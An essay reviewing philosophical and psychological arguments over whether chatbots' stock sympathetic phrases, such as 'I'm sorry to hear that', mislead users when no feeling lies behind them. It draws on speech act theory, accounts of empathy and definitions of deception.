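# Sympathetic phrases from chatbots, and whether expressing empathy without feeling it misleads

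## What "I'm sorry to hear that" says and does

A sympathetic phrase is a stock response to someone's bad news, such as "I'm sorry to hear that". Chatbots often write one before answering a user who mentions an illness, a lost job or a death. Most researchers hold that the chatbot feels nothing when it does this, but they disagree about whether the phrase misleads. Some say it does, because empathy requires shared feeling and the chatbot has none. Others say the comfort is real and the user is not wronged. Still others treat the phrases as politeness or make-believe, in which nobody claims to feel anything. The question matters more now that people take personal troubles to chatbots. The Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* (2026) cites surveys in which nearly a quarter of American adults and 13% of adolescents had used AI for emotional support or mental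 health advice.

Suppose a user writes, "My father died on Tuesday. How do I cancel his phone contract?" The chatbot could open with "I'm sorry to hear that", "That must be very hard", "I understand what you are going through", or "My heart breaks for you", and then give the same practical advice about whom to ring and which documents the company will want.

Taken literally, "I'm sorry to hear that" means that the news has made the speaker sorry. People often use and understand the phrase in a weaker sense, and much of the dispute is about how much weaker that sense is.

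"That must be very hard" describes the user's situation and doesn't mention the speaker. The word "must" marks an inference from the death to what a bereaved person probably goes through. The inference can be wrong, since a user who had not spoken to his father for thirty years may feel relief, or very little.

"I understand what you are going through" is a claim about the speaker's knowledge. Many listeners will also take it to mean that the speaker has been through something similar. If someone whose parents are both alive says it to a friend who has lost a parent, the friend may reply, "You don't understand at all."

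A speaker who says "My heart breaks for you" is using a metaphor to claim grief on the user's behalf. A person who felt only mild regret would be exaggerating by saying this. If a chatbot has no feelings, it has no grief for the metaphor to describe.

### Four uses of "sorry"

Part of the difficulty is that English speakers use "sorry" in several ways. "I'm sorry I broke your cup" is an apology, in which the speaker takes responsibility for something they did. "I'm sorry we ever left that house" expresses regret about a state of affairs without implying that the speaker wronged the listener. "I'm sorry for your loss" is a condolence, usually for a death. The word can also be little more than a convention, as when a colleague mentions a delayed train and someone says "oh, sorry to hear that" without looking up from the screen. Here it acknowledges the news and lets the conversation go on.

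Apologies and condolences call for different replies. "It wasn't your fault" is a sensible answer to an apology, but in reply to a condolence it is either a joke or a misunderstanding, because the person offering condolences never took the blame. In the philosophy thesis *Apology and Sincerity*, Lindblom (2020) argues that a person who apologises takes on commitments concerning justice, agency, norms and intention, and can later go back on any of them. Someone who says "I'm sorry for your loss" does not commit to putting any wrong right.

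Chatbots use "sorry" in most of these ways. *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies* (DeVrio, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) collects chatbot outputs from news articles, research papers and social media. Its examples include "I'm sorry, but I really can't do that", where "sorry" softens a refusal, and "Apologies for the mistake!", which has the form of an apology and raises the separate question of whether a machine can take responsibility for anything.

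### Why an insincere condolence is still a condolence

The philosophical tools for this question come from speech act theory, which starts from the observation that people do things by speaking. Someone who says "I promise" thereby promises. In *How to Do Things with Words*, given as lectures at Harvard in 1955 and published in 1962, Austin called such utterances performatives and distinguished two ways they can go wrong. In the first, the act fails, as when a dignitary says "I open this library" but the key snaps in the lock. In the second, the act succeeds but the speaker lacks the thoughts, feelings or intentions that go with it. Austin's examples of missing feelings are "I congratulate you" from a speaker who is annoyed and "I condole with you" from one without sympathy. He says the speaker without sympathy has still condoled. The act is "not void", though it is insincere, and the speaker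 "had no business" to perform it.

Austin put condoling in a class he called behabitives, along with thanking, apologising and congratulating, and he remarked that this class gives special scope for insincerity. Searle, in *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*, thought the class poorly defined and rebuilt the scheme around a few principles. One is the sincerity condition, the state of mind a speaker must have for the act to be sincere, such as belief for a statement, intention for a promise and regret for an apology. Searle's revised list includes expressives, which Saarland University's *Searle's Classification of Speech Acts* describes as acts that express how the speaker feels. A condolence is an expressive in this sense, because the speaker is responding to a death that both parties already know about, not reporting it.

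On Searle's account, the speaker expresses the state of mind even when she does not have it. An insincere promise still expresses an intention, which is why it sounds odd to say "I promise to come, but I do not intend to". "My condolences, though I feel nothing about it" is odd in the same way. So a condolence presents the speaker as sorry whether or not she is, and the listener is entitled to take it that way.

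"I'm sorry to hear that", however, is not quite "I condole with you". Austin set up a table in which "I apologize" is a pure performative, "I repent" merely a report, and "I am sorry" sits in between as half descriptive. He offered four tests for telling them apart, and it is easy to run the phrase through them:

- One can ask whether a person who said "I'm sorry" really is sorry. Nobody asks, in the same sense, whether a person who said "I apologize" really apologised.
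- One can be sorry without saying a word, but not apologise without some outward act.
- One can be willing to apologise. It makes no sense to be willing to be sorry.
- "I am sorry" can sometimes be literally false, whereas "I apologize" can only be insincere.

On each test, "I'm sorry" behaves at least some of the time like a description of the speaker. Austin concluded that phrases of this kind blur the line between insincerity and falsehood. The difference matters a great deal for the reply about the phone contract. If there is no feeling behind the opening, it is at worst insincere as a pure act of condoling, but untrue if it is also a report.

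"I'm sorry to hear that" may instead belong to another of Austin's categories, "purely polite conventional ritual phrases" such as "I have pleasure in calling upon the next speaker" and "I am sorry to have to say". He thought these were perhaps limited to professions of feeling, including feeling at "hearing something". They are not performatives, and nobody requires the speaker to be sincere. Austin also explained how people come to profess feelings they don't have. Certain feelings count as the fitting response to certain events, but other people cannot see whether we have them, so we say that we do. Saying so then becomes obligatory, "regardless of whether we really feel anything at all". People therefore used unfelt sympathetic phrases long before machines did. It is less clear that "I'm sorry to hear that", said in response to a death, is as empty as a chairman's pleasure in calling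 the next speaker. I think most bereaved people would be hurt to learn that a close friend had meant it that way.

Austin's sincerity rule covers procedures designed for people who have certain thoughts and feelings. A participant who lacks them on the occasion breaks the rule. If a chatbot never has them, there are two ways to apply his theory. Its "I'm sorry to hear that" could be an insincere condolence, complete but defective. Or the chatbot could be the wrong kind of participant, as a passer-by is the wrong person to christen a ship, so that no condolence takes place and the user has only read the words of one.

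Lindblom proposes that an apology is sincere when the speaker's later conduct matches the words, a test that does not depend on the speaker's state of mind. The same test can be applied to condolences. A neighbour who says "I'm sorry" and then brings round a meal has shown that she meant it, whatever she felt as she spoke. By that measure, a chatbot that goes on to explain the phone contract patiently and correctly does a little of what would follow a sincere condolence, though it will not ring the next week to ask how the funeral went.

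### Sympathy and the kinds of empathy

People who object that a chatbot "has no empathy" may mean several things, since the word covers several abilities. Schaich Borg and Read (2024), in *What Is Required for Empathic AI?*, separate three that most accounts recognise:

- Cognitive empathy is recognising and understanding what another person feels, thinks or knows.
- Affective empathy is feeling something of what the other person feels. Some writers call it emotional sharing.
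- Motivational empathy is caring about the other person's welfare and wanting to help. Schaich Borg and Read call it motivated empathy, and others call it compassion or concern.

In most of this literature, sympathy is another name for motivational empathy, which is concern for someone together with a wish to relieve their suffering. A person can have it without sharing the other's feeling, as when someone feels sorry for a frightened child without being frightened.

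The three can occur separately. Schaich Borg and Read cite clinical work on people who are poor at working out what others know or believe but respond to others' emotions in the usual way, and on people with the opposite pattern. In brain studies, cognitive and affective empathy involve different networks. Psychologists also test cognitive empathy without involving feeling. In one well-known test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, Anne moves it to a box, and the person taking the test must say where Sally will look for it. Answering correctly only requires working out what Sally saw and therefore believes.

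Researchers disagree about which of these the word "empathy" requires. Schaich Borg and Read quote a definition by Smith (2017) on which a person empathises only if she is consciously aware of what the other's state feels like. A system without consciousness cannot meet that definition. They also quote McCarthy (1992), who wrote about therapy that "the sole judge of empathy is the receiver". By that standard, a reply that makes the grieving user feel understood would count as empathy. Definitions between these two require accuracy, a motive to help, or helpful action. Schaich Borg and Read decline to pick a true definition and argue that the developer of each application should work out which abilities it needs. The psychologist Mark Davis told the Association for Psychological Science that in his field, "Everybody comes up with a definition, but nobody agrees." He and his co-authors want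 researchers to name the specific process when they report findings, instead of using the general word.

The four openings express different kinds of empathy. "That must be very hard" and "I understand what you are going through" express cognitive empathy, while "My heart breaks for you" expresses affective empathy. "I'm sorry to hear that" mostly expresses concern, though it also claims some feeling if read literally. Expressed empathy means words that show understanding, shared feeling or care, whatever the sender's inner state. Perceived empathy means how empathetic a reader or recipient judges a message to be. Both can be high when the sender has no affective empathy.

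A sentence can also suggest something it does not state, as a study by DeVrio and colleagues illustrates. They took 395 chatbot outputs from 50 sources and marked every expression that a reader might find human-like, with at least two researchers on each output. From these they built a list of 19 types. They class "I'm sorry to hear that you're feeling sad. That can be really tough" as an expression of emotion, reasoning that recognising an emotion in someone else implies a capacity to feel it. They class "That's totally understandable. Life can be a lot sometimes" the same way, though it mentions no speaker, and "I understand your interest" as an expression of intelligence. By this reasoning, even "That must be very hard" would suggest a speaker with feelings, though it does not state that there is one. The reasoning is open to doubt, because in people the ability to recognise a feeling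 can be separate from the ability to share it. The researchers also deliberately marked generously and did not test how ordinary users read the phrases, so their list shows what might lead a reader to see a person in the text. They note that thanks and apologies express an emotion only to a reader who takes them as sincere, and are otherwise read as politeness.

### Lying, misleading and deceiving

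Critics of sympathetic phrases seldom say that chatbots lie, because lying is traditionally defined by what the speaker believes and intends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives that definition as making a statement to someone else that one believes is false, with the intention that the other person believe it is true. According to the paper *Lying and Deception*, several philosophers have argued that one can lie without intending to deceive. Even then, the speaker must believe the statement is false.

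A call-centre clerk who feels no sorrow but tells a bereaved caller "I'm sorry to hear that" probably does not lie on this definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a servant who tells an unwelcome visitor "Madam is not at home" when both understand that she does not want to see him. The servant does not lie, because he does not intend the visitor to believe the literal words. The same is true of the clerk if the caller takes the phrase as a polite formula. If the clerk wants the caller to believe that he feels sorrow, he lies or comes close to it.

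A chatbot could lie only if it had the right sort of beliefs and intentions, which many people doubt. The people behind it certainly have them, and under the traditional definition of lying, a person can lie to others through a machine, for example by typing false answers to the questions on a bank's cash machine. Likewise, a company could be lying through its chatbot if it scripted "our hearts are breaking for you" to make customers believe in a grief that nobody at the company felt. When a phrase comes from training instead of a script, it is much harder to find anyone who intended it.

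Misleading is broader. A speaker misleads when her words, true or false, lead the listener to a false belief. In the encyclopedia's example, John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers that Valentino has been ill for two weeks, which is true, but she went out with him the night before. Mary means to mislead John, but words can also mislead when nobody means them to, as an out-of-date timetable does.

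There is less agreement about what counts as deceiving. In everyday speech, the word usually implies a purpose. In passages reproduced as *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying*, the philosopher Joseph Ellin says deception includes true but misleading statements, actions that give a false impression, and deliberate silence that leads someone to a wrong conclusion. He adds that it "can be inadvertent". Under a definition like his, a machine with no intentions might still deceive, and critics of chatbots' sympathetic phrases have based arguments on that possibility.

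### How a language model comes to write the phrase

These chatbots run on large language models, programs that generate text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Developers first train the models on an enormous body of human writing, including many messages about deaths and many replies to them, which tend to open in a few familiar ways. So when the user writes that his father died on Tuesday, a condolence is a likely continuation.

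Mark Thornton, a psychologist at Dartmouth College, compares the result to a crowd's guesses at the weight of an animal at a livestock fair in 1906, which varied widely but had a remarkably accurate average. In his account, which the Association for Psychological Science reports, a model blends the consoling words of very many people and loses the clumsiness of each, so the user receives "a synthesis of human empathy". If Thornton is right, the phrase comes partly from real sympathy that other people felt about other deaths. The comparison also fits how conventional the openings are, since an average keeps what most people say.

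Developers then train the model further on human preferences. People read two or more replies to the same message and mark the one they prefer. In a common version, the developers train a second model to predict these choices, then adjust the chatbot to write more replies that the second model scores highly. If the people comparing replies tend to prefer one that mentions the father's death before the phone contract, the adjusted chatbot will open that way more often. They judge the text and cannot check whether any feeling lies behind it.

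DeVrio and colleagues describe rules for dialogue systems, from earlier work by Glaese and colleagues, under which a system should not claim to have a body, relationships, opinions or emotions, or pretend to be human. Developers who enforced these rules strictly would get fewer replies like "My heart breaks for you". Whether they allowed "I'm sorry to hear that" would depend on whether they read it as a claim to an emotion.

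### The premise that nothing is felt

The dispute depends on the premise that chatbots write these phrases without feeling. The Association for Psychological Science states flatly that language models have no emotions, do not experience grief, and do not care whether a user is suffering. Most psychologists and philosophers who write about sympathetic phrases assume the same, including many who see no harm in them.

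A minority disagrees or leaves the question open. DeVrio and colleagues mention Google engineer Blake Lemoine, who asserted that the company's LaMDA model was a person and that people should treat it as one. They also list a work titled "Could a Large Language Model Be Conscious?" Chatbots have produced statements on both sides. One output in the collection describes heartfelt exchanges as feeling authentic, and another, from a chatbot on Character.ai, reads "i might not be truly sentient, I am not quite sure."

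A chatbot's statements about its own feelings are poor evidence of whether it has any. A model trained on human writing would talk about feelings in the first person whether or not it had them, because the people who wrote its training text talked that way. A model trained to deny having feelings would also deny them in either case. Even if a chatbot has inner states of some kind, "I'm sorry to hear that" would be sincere only if one of those states were something like sorrow or concern about the death of this user's father.

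## The view that empathy needs shared feeling, so the phrases mislead

Many philosophers, psychologists and clinicians think that chatbots' sympathetic phrases mislead people because there is no feeling behind them. They argue that empathy requires an emotional response to another person's trouble, which a chatbot cannot have, and that words like "I'm sorry to hear that" give users the false impression that it can. Such worries are common in the literature on mental health chatbots. *Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care* covers 101 articles, 29 of which discuss empathy or the lack of a human presence.

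### What a clinician's feeling does

Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather (2021), in *In principle obstacles for empathic AI*, give the most detailed defense of the claim that empathy needs shared feeling. They write only about patient care and do not object to AI in diagnosis or data gathering. They hold that empathic AI in patient care is "impossible, immoral, or both", and that no improvement in design or computing power would change this.

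They begin with clinical empathy, which they define as "emotion-guided imagining" of what a particular moment feels like or means to the patient. A doctor who gives someone a cancer diagnosis tries to imagine how it feels to this patient, given the rest of his life, rather than how she would feel on hearing it. As he becomes frightened, she picks up some of his fear, which sets the mood of what she imagines and brings related thoughts to mind. She cannot simply decide to resonate with him in this way, but she can decide to pay attention, which often leads to resonance and so helps her imagine his situation better.

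Montemayor and his co-authors argue that this makes medicine better as well as kinder. Patients often begin with hints, such as saying anxiously that a headache "just kept coming back", and tell the doctor more only if she seems to grasp why it matters to them. What they then tell her can affect the diagnosis, for example whether exhaustion or depression came first. Patients fail to follow about half of all medical recommendations, but they are more likely to follow them if they trust the doctor, and they trust her more if she seems genuinely worried when they describe something worrying. Cancer patients who sensed empathy when they discussed their diagnosis coped better and looked for treatment and support groups more actively.

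All of this evidence concerns what patients perceived, so it does not show that the doctor's feeling, rather than her manner, produced the benefit. A doctor with an excellent manner whose mind was elsewhere might get the same results, at least for a while. Montemayor and his co-authors would expect her to miss the hints. That is plausible, but it is a prediction about performance, and researchers could test a chatbot on it too.

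Montemayor and colleagues base their claim that no machine can empathise on an idea from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. Someone who says "My head aches" is expressing pain, not drawing a conclusion from evidence, whereas saying that Jones is sad requires evidence from how Jones behaves. Montemayor and colleagues argue that when we empathise, another person's sadness moves us first, and we then imagine what they feel. We don't get there by seeing Jones hang his head, recalling that we hang ours when we are sad, and inferring that he is sad. A machine, they argue, can only infer. Given the message about the phone contract, it can work out that people whose fathers have just died are usually grieving, and that this user probably is too. They would not count that as empathy even when the conclusion is right.

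One could reply that a good enough imitation of empathy would do. They call this imitation "empathy*" and object that it lacks any intention to help. They argue that a system without motives can attend to the right things only by accident, so vulnerable people would depend on luck. This is the weakest part of the argument. A thermostat has no motives, yet it reliably keeps a room warm. Likewise, developers can train a chatbot on enough examples of helpful replies that it responds suitably to most bereaved people. A motive may matter more in unusual cases, when the standard response does not fit and someone who cares would keep looking for what is wrong. They do not compare how people and machines do in such cases.

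Montemayor and colleagues say that their case against AI empathy does not depend on conscious feeling, although San Francisco State University's *In New Paper, Faculty Members Argue AI Is No Substitute for Empathy* (2021) reproduces a newspaper summary along the lines of "machines have no feelings, so they cannot empathise". In their view, the person who empathises need not be in any state that feels a certain way to her, so long as she is an emotional being whose attention follows the other person's changes of feeling. They add that a future conscious machine without a living body would also be unable to empathise, because it would lack the social and emotional motivation behind that attention. This protects their argument from the objection that machines might turn out to be conscious. But their claim that empathy does not depend on conscious feeling is hard to reconcile with other passages,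 where they say that AI cannot empathise because empathy rests on biological mental experiences, including the experience of resonating with someone.

### Matching feelings, unique importance and a mortal body

For the philosopher Catrin Misselhorn, feeling is essential. In a 2024 essay for The Conversation, she sets three criteria for genuine empathy:

- Congruence: the person who empathises feels what it is like to have the other's emotion in that situation. Understanding the emotion is not enough.
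- Asymmetry: she has the emotion only because the other person has it, and it suits his situation better than hers. Two parents who are both delighted by their child's progress share a joy, but neither is empathising.
- Other-awareness: she is at least dimly aware that the feeling is about someone else. A small child who cries because another child is crying has merely caught the emotion.

An artificial system does not know what it is like to feel anything, so it fails the congruence test, and the other two tests need not be considered.

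These criteria also rule out most human condolences. A colleague who hears that the user's father has died can sincerely say "I'm sorry to hear that" out of concern for the user, without feeling anything like a son's grief. A speaker can therefore fail Misselhorn's test without misleading anyone, because the phrase doesn't imply the shared feeling that the test requires. "My heart breaks for you" comes much closer to implying it.

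Perry (2023), in *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy*, tries to explain why people respond well to an AI's sympathetic messages until they learn that an AI wrote them. Tagesson and Stenseke (2024), in *Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, quote her two explanations. The first is that knowing an AI produced the words "demolishes any potential for sensing that one's pain or joy is genuinely being shared". The second is that human empathy is tiring and limited, so a person who feels it for you shows that you matter to them. An AI's sympathy takes no emotion or time, so it cannot show that the recipient holds "any unique importance". In 2026, Perry returned to the idea of empathy as a signal.

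Tagesson and Stenseke concede that AI may never share feelings, but they reject both explanations. They argue that the value of empathy cannot depend only on the recipient's attitude, since a parent's empathy is valuable even if the child does not recognise it. Attitudes also change. In an experiment they cite, researchers led participants to believe that an AI had caring motives, manipulative motives or none, and those in the caring group found it more empathetic. As for cost, they cite a study in which people who learned that empathy is unlimited became more empathic and were more likely to hug a member of another social group. They doubt that the people who were hugged would have valued the hug less on learning this. They also suggest that a future AI could be tuned to one person and treat that person as more important than anyone else.

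The example of the parent does little to defend chatbots. The parent's empathy keeps its value when the child misses it because the parent really does feel and care, which most people think a chatbot does not. The experiment on motives is also a problem for Tagesson and Stenseke, because people found an AI more empathetic when told that it cares, and a critic would call that misleading. Their argument about effort is stronger, though a hug still takes time and a little courage, whatever the person giving it believes about empathy. Perry's point about effort also has less force against "I'm sorry to hear that" than against longer expressions of sympathy, because people say that phrase to each other all the time with almost no effort, and nobody takes it as proof that they are uniquely important.

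A more recent version of the view starts from biology. O'Driscoll and Dechant, in *Processed Empathy*, a short position paper for a 2026 workshop, argue that care is rooted in autopoiesis, the process by which a living thing maintains itself against decay. On their account, things matter to living beings because they can be hurt and can die, and they resonate with others because they know how fragile life is. They write that "an entity that cannot die cannot care" in the sense that healing requires. They borrow an analogy from Bekkers and Ciaunica that a computer can simulate a rainstorm perfectly without anything getting wet. Likewise, it can process the information that a user is sad and predict a comforting answer without feeling sad. They therefore call a chatbot's claims to feel "ontological gaslighting". *Why care resists coding* also grounds care in shared vulnerability, but it mainly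 targets AI that replaces human contact with patients. It treats AI that helps clinicians differently, so long as people remain answerable for what patients hear.

Nothing gets wet in a simulated storm, but a simulated calculator really does add, so the analogy helps only if caring is more like getting wet than like adding, which is what the two sides disagree about. The link with death is also open to doubt. Many religious people believe in a God who cannot die and who pities human beings, and even if they are wrong, they do not seem to be contradicting themselves. O'Driscoll and Dechant do offer a reason why a language model in particular might not care about anything, which is that nothing in the conversation can go well or badly for it.

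### From "no empathy" to "misleading"

If one of these accounts is right and chatbots have no empathy, they would mislead people only by expressing it. According to *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy*, a reply that seems to share the user's experience "will be untruthful" however eloquent it is, because the AI shares no experience. Montemayor and colleagues go further and call simulated empathy "manipulative and misleading to the recipient", because it triggers brain responses that belong to dealings with other people when no living being is in tune with the recipient. Sherry Turkle, who has long studied how people relate to machines, speaks of "pretend empathy".

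Sharkey and Sharkey (2020), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, argue that a machine can deceive people without anyone intending it. They are replying to Sorell and Draper, who defend the use of Paro, a furry robot seal, in therapy for older people. Sorell and Draper see no deception because nobody means the patients to think that Paro is a real seal. Sharkey and Sharkey hold that a person is deceived if she believes that a robot has emotions and cares about her, whatever the manufacturer intended.

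They support this with cases in which nobody intends to deceive. Birds could safely eat the viceroy butterfly, but they leave it alone because it has the markings of the inedible monarch. Some people with dementia come to believe that a doll made only for children's play is a real baby, and they try to feed it or give up their own beds for it.

The viceroy intends nothing, but it has its markings because they fool birds: butterflies that looked more like monarchs got eaten less. The doll's looks have no such history with dementia patients, so saying that it deceives them is a bit like saying that water deceives us when it makes a straight stick look bent. A chatbot's "I'm sorry to hear that" could be like either, depending on why the people who compare replies during training prefer the phrase. If they prefer it because it makes them feel that someone cares, the chatbot resembles the butterfly.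 If they prefer it because it is polite to mention a death before discussing a phone contract, the resemblance is much weaker.

Sharkey and Sharkey do not consider all deception in robotics wrong. They think it is wrong when it harms individuals or society, whatever anyone intended, and they accept that some robot pets do vulnerable people good. On their account, a user who briefly believes that the chatbot is sorry, gets his answer and closes the window has been deceived but probably not wronged. They hold developers and sellers partly responsible for harm that those developers and sellers should have foreseen. They take this from Matthias, who argues that a machine's "I love you" necessarily involves deception, because the machine lacks the corresponding state of mind, but that its makers may have foreseen the deception without intending it. A company that trains a chatbot to tell lonely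 people that its heart breaks for them would struggle to argue that it could not have known some of them would believe it.

### False beliefs without a deceiver

Many philosophers still think that deception requires an intention to mislead. If they are right, it is unclear that a human-like chatbot always deceives its users. Beatrice Marchegiani's argument avoids this problem. Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues (2026) report in *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising* that, for her, what matters is the "anthropomorphic false beliefs" that chatbots encourage and what those beliefs do to users' autonomy. Even without deception, users may hold false beliefs and make decisions based on them.

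In an earlier essay on the Practical Ethics blog, Marchegiani explained the link with autonomy by discussing people who wrongly think they are talking to a human. She borrowed a standard from medical consent, which requires doctors to give patients material information, roughly what a reasonable person in the patient's position would consider when deciding. Mistaking a chatbot for a human can undermine autonomy in the same way as lacking such information. Public Citizen's *Chatbots Are Not People* (2023) sets a similar threshold for deception, under which human-like AI needs no goals of its own if it can systematically induce false beliefs.

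The same question applies to feelings. Whether the chatbot is sorry that the user's father died is not material to cancelling the phone contract, because he will ring the same company and send the same documents either way. But suppose he goes on to talk about how badly he is sleeping, and decides not to ring his sister because she is busy and the chatbot seems to care. A reasonable person in his position would want to know that the chatbot does not care. So a phrase that was harmless at the start of a conversation can become a serious matter an hour later, even though the chatbot's inner state has not changed.

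This argument depends on the user having the false belief. Ferrario and colleagues also describe Bakir and McStay's view that deception can be acceptable when users knowingly go along with the illusion and nobody has malign motives. Misselhorn doubts that knowing protects users much. She points out that people who know a machine has no feelings still react to it with empathy, partly through perceptual processes outside their conscious control, and she concludes that machines designed to appear to have feelings always have a manipulative character. But people can react this way without believing anything false, as when they cry at films without thinking that the actors have died, and few call the director manipulative in any sinister sense. Misselhorn is more persuasive about what companies do with the reaction, such as getting users to pay for a premium level or hand over their data. That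 complaint is about exploitation, and it would stand even if the user believed nothing false.

In *Does it matter if empathic AI has no empathy?*, Shteynberg, Halpern and colleagues (2024) draw on a thought experiment that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1974. Nozick imagined a machine that could give you any experiences you liked. You would seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. He thought most people would refuse to plug in, because they want to do things and have real friends, not just feel as though they do. A bereaved man may likewise want someone to care that his father has died, which is different from feeling as though someone cares.

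Nozick's thought experiment supports the idea that unfelt sympathy lacks something valuable, but it gives much less support to the charge that the phrases mislead. People in Nozick's tank believe that their friends are real, whereas most chatbot users know that they are typing to a program. Chatbot users also give up very little, since they can close the window and ring a friend. And some people might refuse the tank simply because they are attached to their current lives. The thought experiment fits best when a user has let the chatbot replace people who would have cared.

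The publications on this side of the debate are less independent than they may appear from their number. Perry, Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather all co-wrote the ten-author paper with Shteynberg, and Montemayor was a reviewer of Perry's 2023 article.

### If understanding is enough

Some accounts of empathy do not require feeling. According to *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings*, health care usually defines empathy as understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding, which an AI system can plausibly do. Montemayor and colleagues, who claim that empathic AI is impossible, allow that AI may be quite good at cognitive empathy. Their claim therefore fails if "empathy" means cognitive empathy.

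The objection to particular phrases holds up better under the looser definition of empathy, because it depends on what the phrases express and not on what "empathy" means. "My heart breaks for you" is no truer under that definition. "I understand what you are going through" benefits most from it, since a system that had correctly worked out the user's feelings could say this with some justification. "I'm sorry to hear that" is the difficult case, because a system can understand someone perfectly without being concerned about them. Defending that phrase would also require a looser definition of concern, for example one based on later conduct, as in Lindblom's treatment of apologies.

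The looser definition also does not settle what companies may call their products. Montemayor and colleagues allow that a competent patient who knows he is using AI might benefit from something like a smart journal that gives feedback on his emotions, but they object to calling it empathy. They think the label can mislead the public even when people know that an AI is listening, and that it can lower what patients expect from human staff at a time when health systems are short of money for them. A hospital could advertise an "empathic assistant" that meets the textbook definition and still mislead patients who take the word to mean that somebody cares about them.

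The looser definition of empathy helps least in therapy and in the long-term treatment of chronic illness, where, as Schaich Borg and Read note, feeling cared for goes along with better health. Some researchers argue that patients must also perceive that the person treating them is genuinely motivated by their good. If those researchers are right, a chatbot that only understands will not be enough, and an ill patient who relies on it will get the full benefit only by falsely believing that it cares.

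## The view that the comfort is real and no wrong is done

Defenders of chatbots' sympathetic phrases mostly agree with critics that a chatbot feels nothing, but they see no wrong if users feel better and nobody has tricked them. Some even argue that a machine that consistently behaves as if it cared isn't deceiving anyone.

### Comfort without a comforter

Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues (2024) argue in *In praise of empathic AI* that an AI's expressions of empathy can benefit people by leaving them feeling understood and cared for. They are three psychologists and a philosopher who had disagreed in the past about the nature and value of empathy, and they take no position on whether an AI can have it. When they asked ChatGPT for empathy without advice, it expressed sorrow at their worries and joy at their successes. It also told them that it could not share feelings as humans do, and they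 wonder how much such disclaimers matter.

They think people can benefit even while believing that the empathy is simulated, much as viewers become absorbed in the life of a television character. People confide more readily in a virtual agent because they worry less about being judged, and in one study they felt as good after confiding in a chatbot as after confiding in a person. The article also mentions Replika, a companion chatbot that then had two million users, some of whom regarded it as a boyfriend or girlfriend. Replika is a doubtful example, because someone in love with a chatbot may no longer think its affection is simulated. The study of confiding is better evidence, but some of the relief presumably comes from putting the trouble into words, which a diary also allows, so it is hard to know how much the sympathetic phrases add.

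Inzlicht and colleagues also argue that chatbots avoid some failings of human empathy. People tire of empathising and tend to avoid it with strangers. They feel more for members of their own ethnic, racial or religious group, and they sometimes treat others unfairly to help the person they feel for. ChatGPT did not seem to have these tendencies when the researchers gave it prompts inspired by classic experiments on empathy.

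This was informal testing of one chatbot. Even if the result holds generally, impartiality is less of an achievement for a system that cares about nobody than for a nurse who has a favourite patient and treats the others just as well. The user still benefits, because his sister may be short with him after hearing about the funeral six times in a week, while the chatbot will answer the seventh message as kindly as the first. The psychologist Desmond Ong similarly told the Association for Psychological Science that he can text an AI at two in the morning and it will stay with his problem for as long as he needs.

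Although Inzlicht and colleagues praise empathic AI, they call it "dishonest and manipulative" to deploy it without transparency, because users deserve to know that the source, by most people's intuitions, has no real emotions. A notice reading "You are chatting with an AI assistant" is not enough to meet this condition, because it identifies the writer of the condolence but leaves users to work out that no one feels the sympathy expressed.

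They concede several other dangers:

- People may feel most cared for when someone has made an effort for them in particular, as Perry argues. They call this an open empirical question.
- Someone used to tireless sympathy may find the limited sympathy of friends disappointing and end up lonelier.
- People may leave the work of consoling others to AI and get worse at it, as drivers who rely on GPS may get worse at finding their way.
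- A chatbot's sympathy may incline users to serve the interests of the company that made it.
- Unconditional empathy may encourage people in harmful behaviour, such as exploiting someone close to them.

Some evidence now supports the worry about leaving consolation to machines. *Go Cry to GPT* reports four studies of what its abstract calls "empathy offloading". People who thought AI more capable of empathy were less willing to empathise with others who were suffering, and an experiment indicated that the belief causes the reluctance. This harm can occur even when no one is deceived about the chatbot they are using, and it falls partly on third parties, such as a friend who gets a link to a chatbot instead of a phone call. So even if a sympathetic phrase does the user no wrong, such phrases may still do harm.

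Jason D'Cruz, the philosopher in the group, has since been much harsher about chatbot apologies. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025), in *Chatbot apologies*, conclude that these are "bullshit". People apologise to express remorse, take responsibility and repair trust, and the three philosophers doubt that a chatbot is the kind of agent that can do so. D'Cruz can consistently hold both positions, because an apology fails if it makes nobody answerable, whereas comfort can succeed without anyone being answerable for it, as when a person finds consolation in music without knowing or caring who wrote it.

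### Danaher on outward behaviour

The philosopher John Danaher argues that an expression of feeling by a machine is usually not deceptive at all. Danaher, in *Robot Betrayal*, writes about robots with bodies, but his definitions cover speech and carry over to chatbots easily. On his account, a robot deceives when it uses a signal in a way that violates the expectations people normally attach to it, and this serves some further end, either the robot's own or that of someone behind it. He distinguishes three forms by what the signal is about:

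- External state deception concerns the world outside the robot. A medical robot might give a patient a misleading impression of his health to tempt him into treatment he does not need.
- Superficial state deception is signalling an inner state or capacity that the robot lacks. Critics put robots that cry or express concern for their users here.
- Hidden state deception is concealing a capacity or state that the robot does have. In an example Danaher borrows, a robot seems to look away from its user while a concealed camera goes on recording her.

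A critic would class "I'm sorry to hear that" as superficial state deception. Danaher rejects the charge because of a theory he calls ethical behaviourism, which holds that if a robot's behaviour suggests a feeling or intention, people are warranted in believing it has one, at least when deciding how to treat it and what to make of the relationship. This is a claim about evidence, and Danaher remains agnostic about what feelings ultimately are.

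Danaher's argument starts from human relationships. He knows that he loves his partner because he feels it, but she has to go by what he says and does, as everyone does with other people's feelings. He doubts that living tissue or a brain is what makes a person's expressions genuine. He points out that some people with hydrocephalus lack much of the usual brain tissue and behave much like anyone else, and nobody dismisses their feelings as fake. If a person turned out to have no brain at all and still behaved normally, he thinks it would be hard to justify treating her feelings as fake either.

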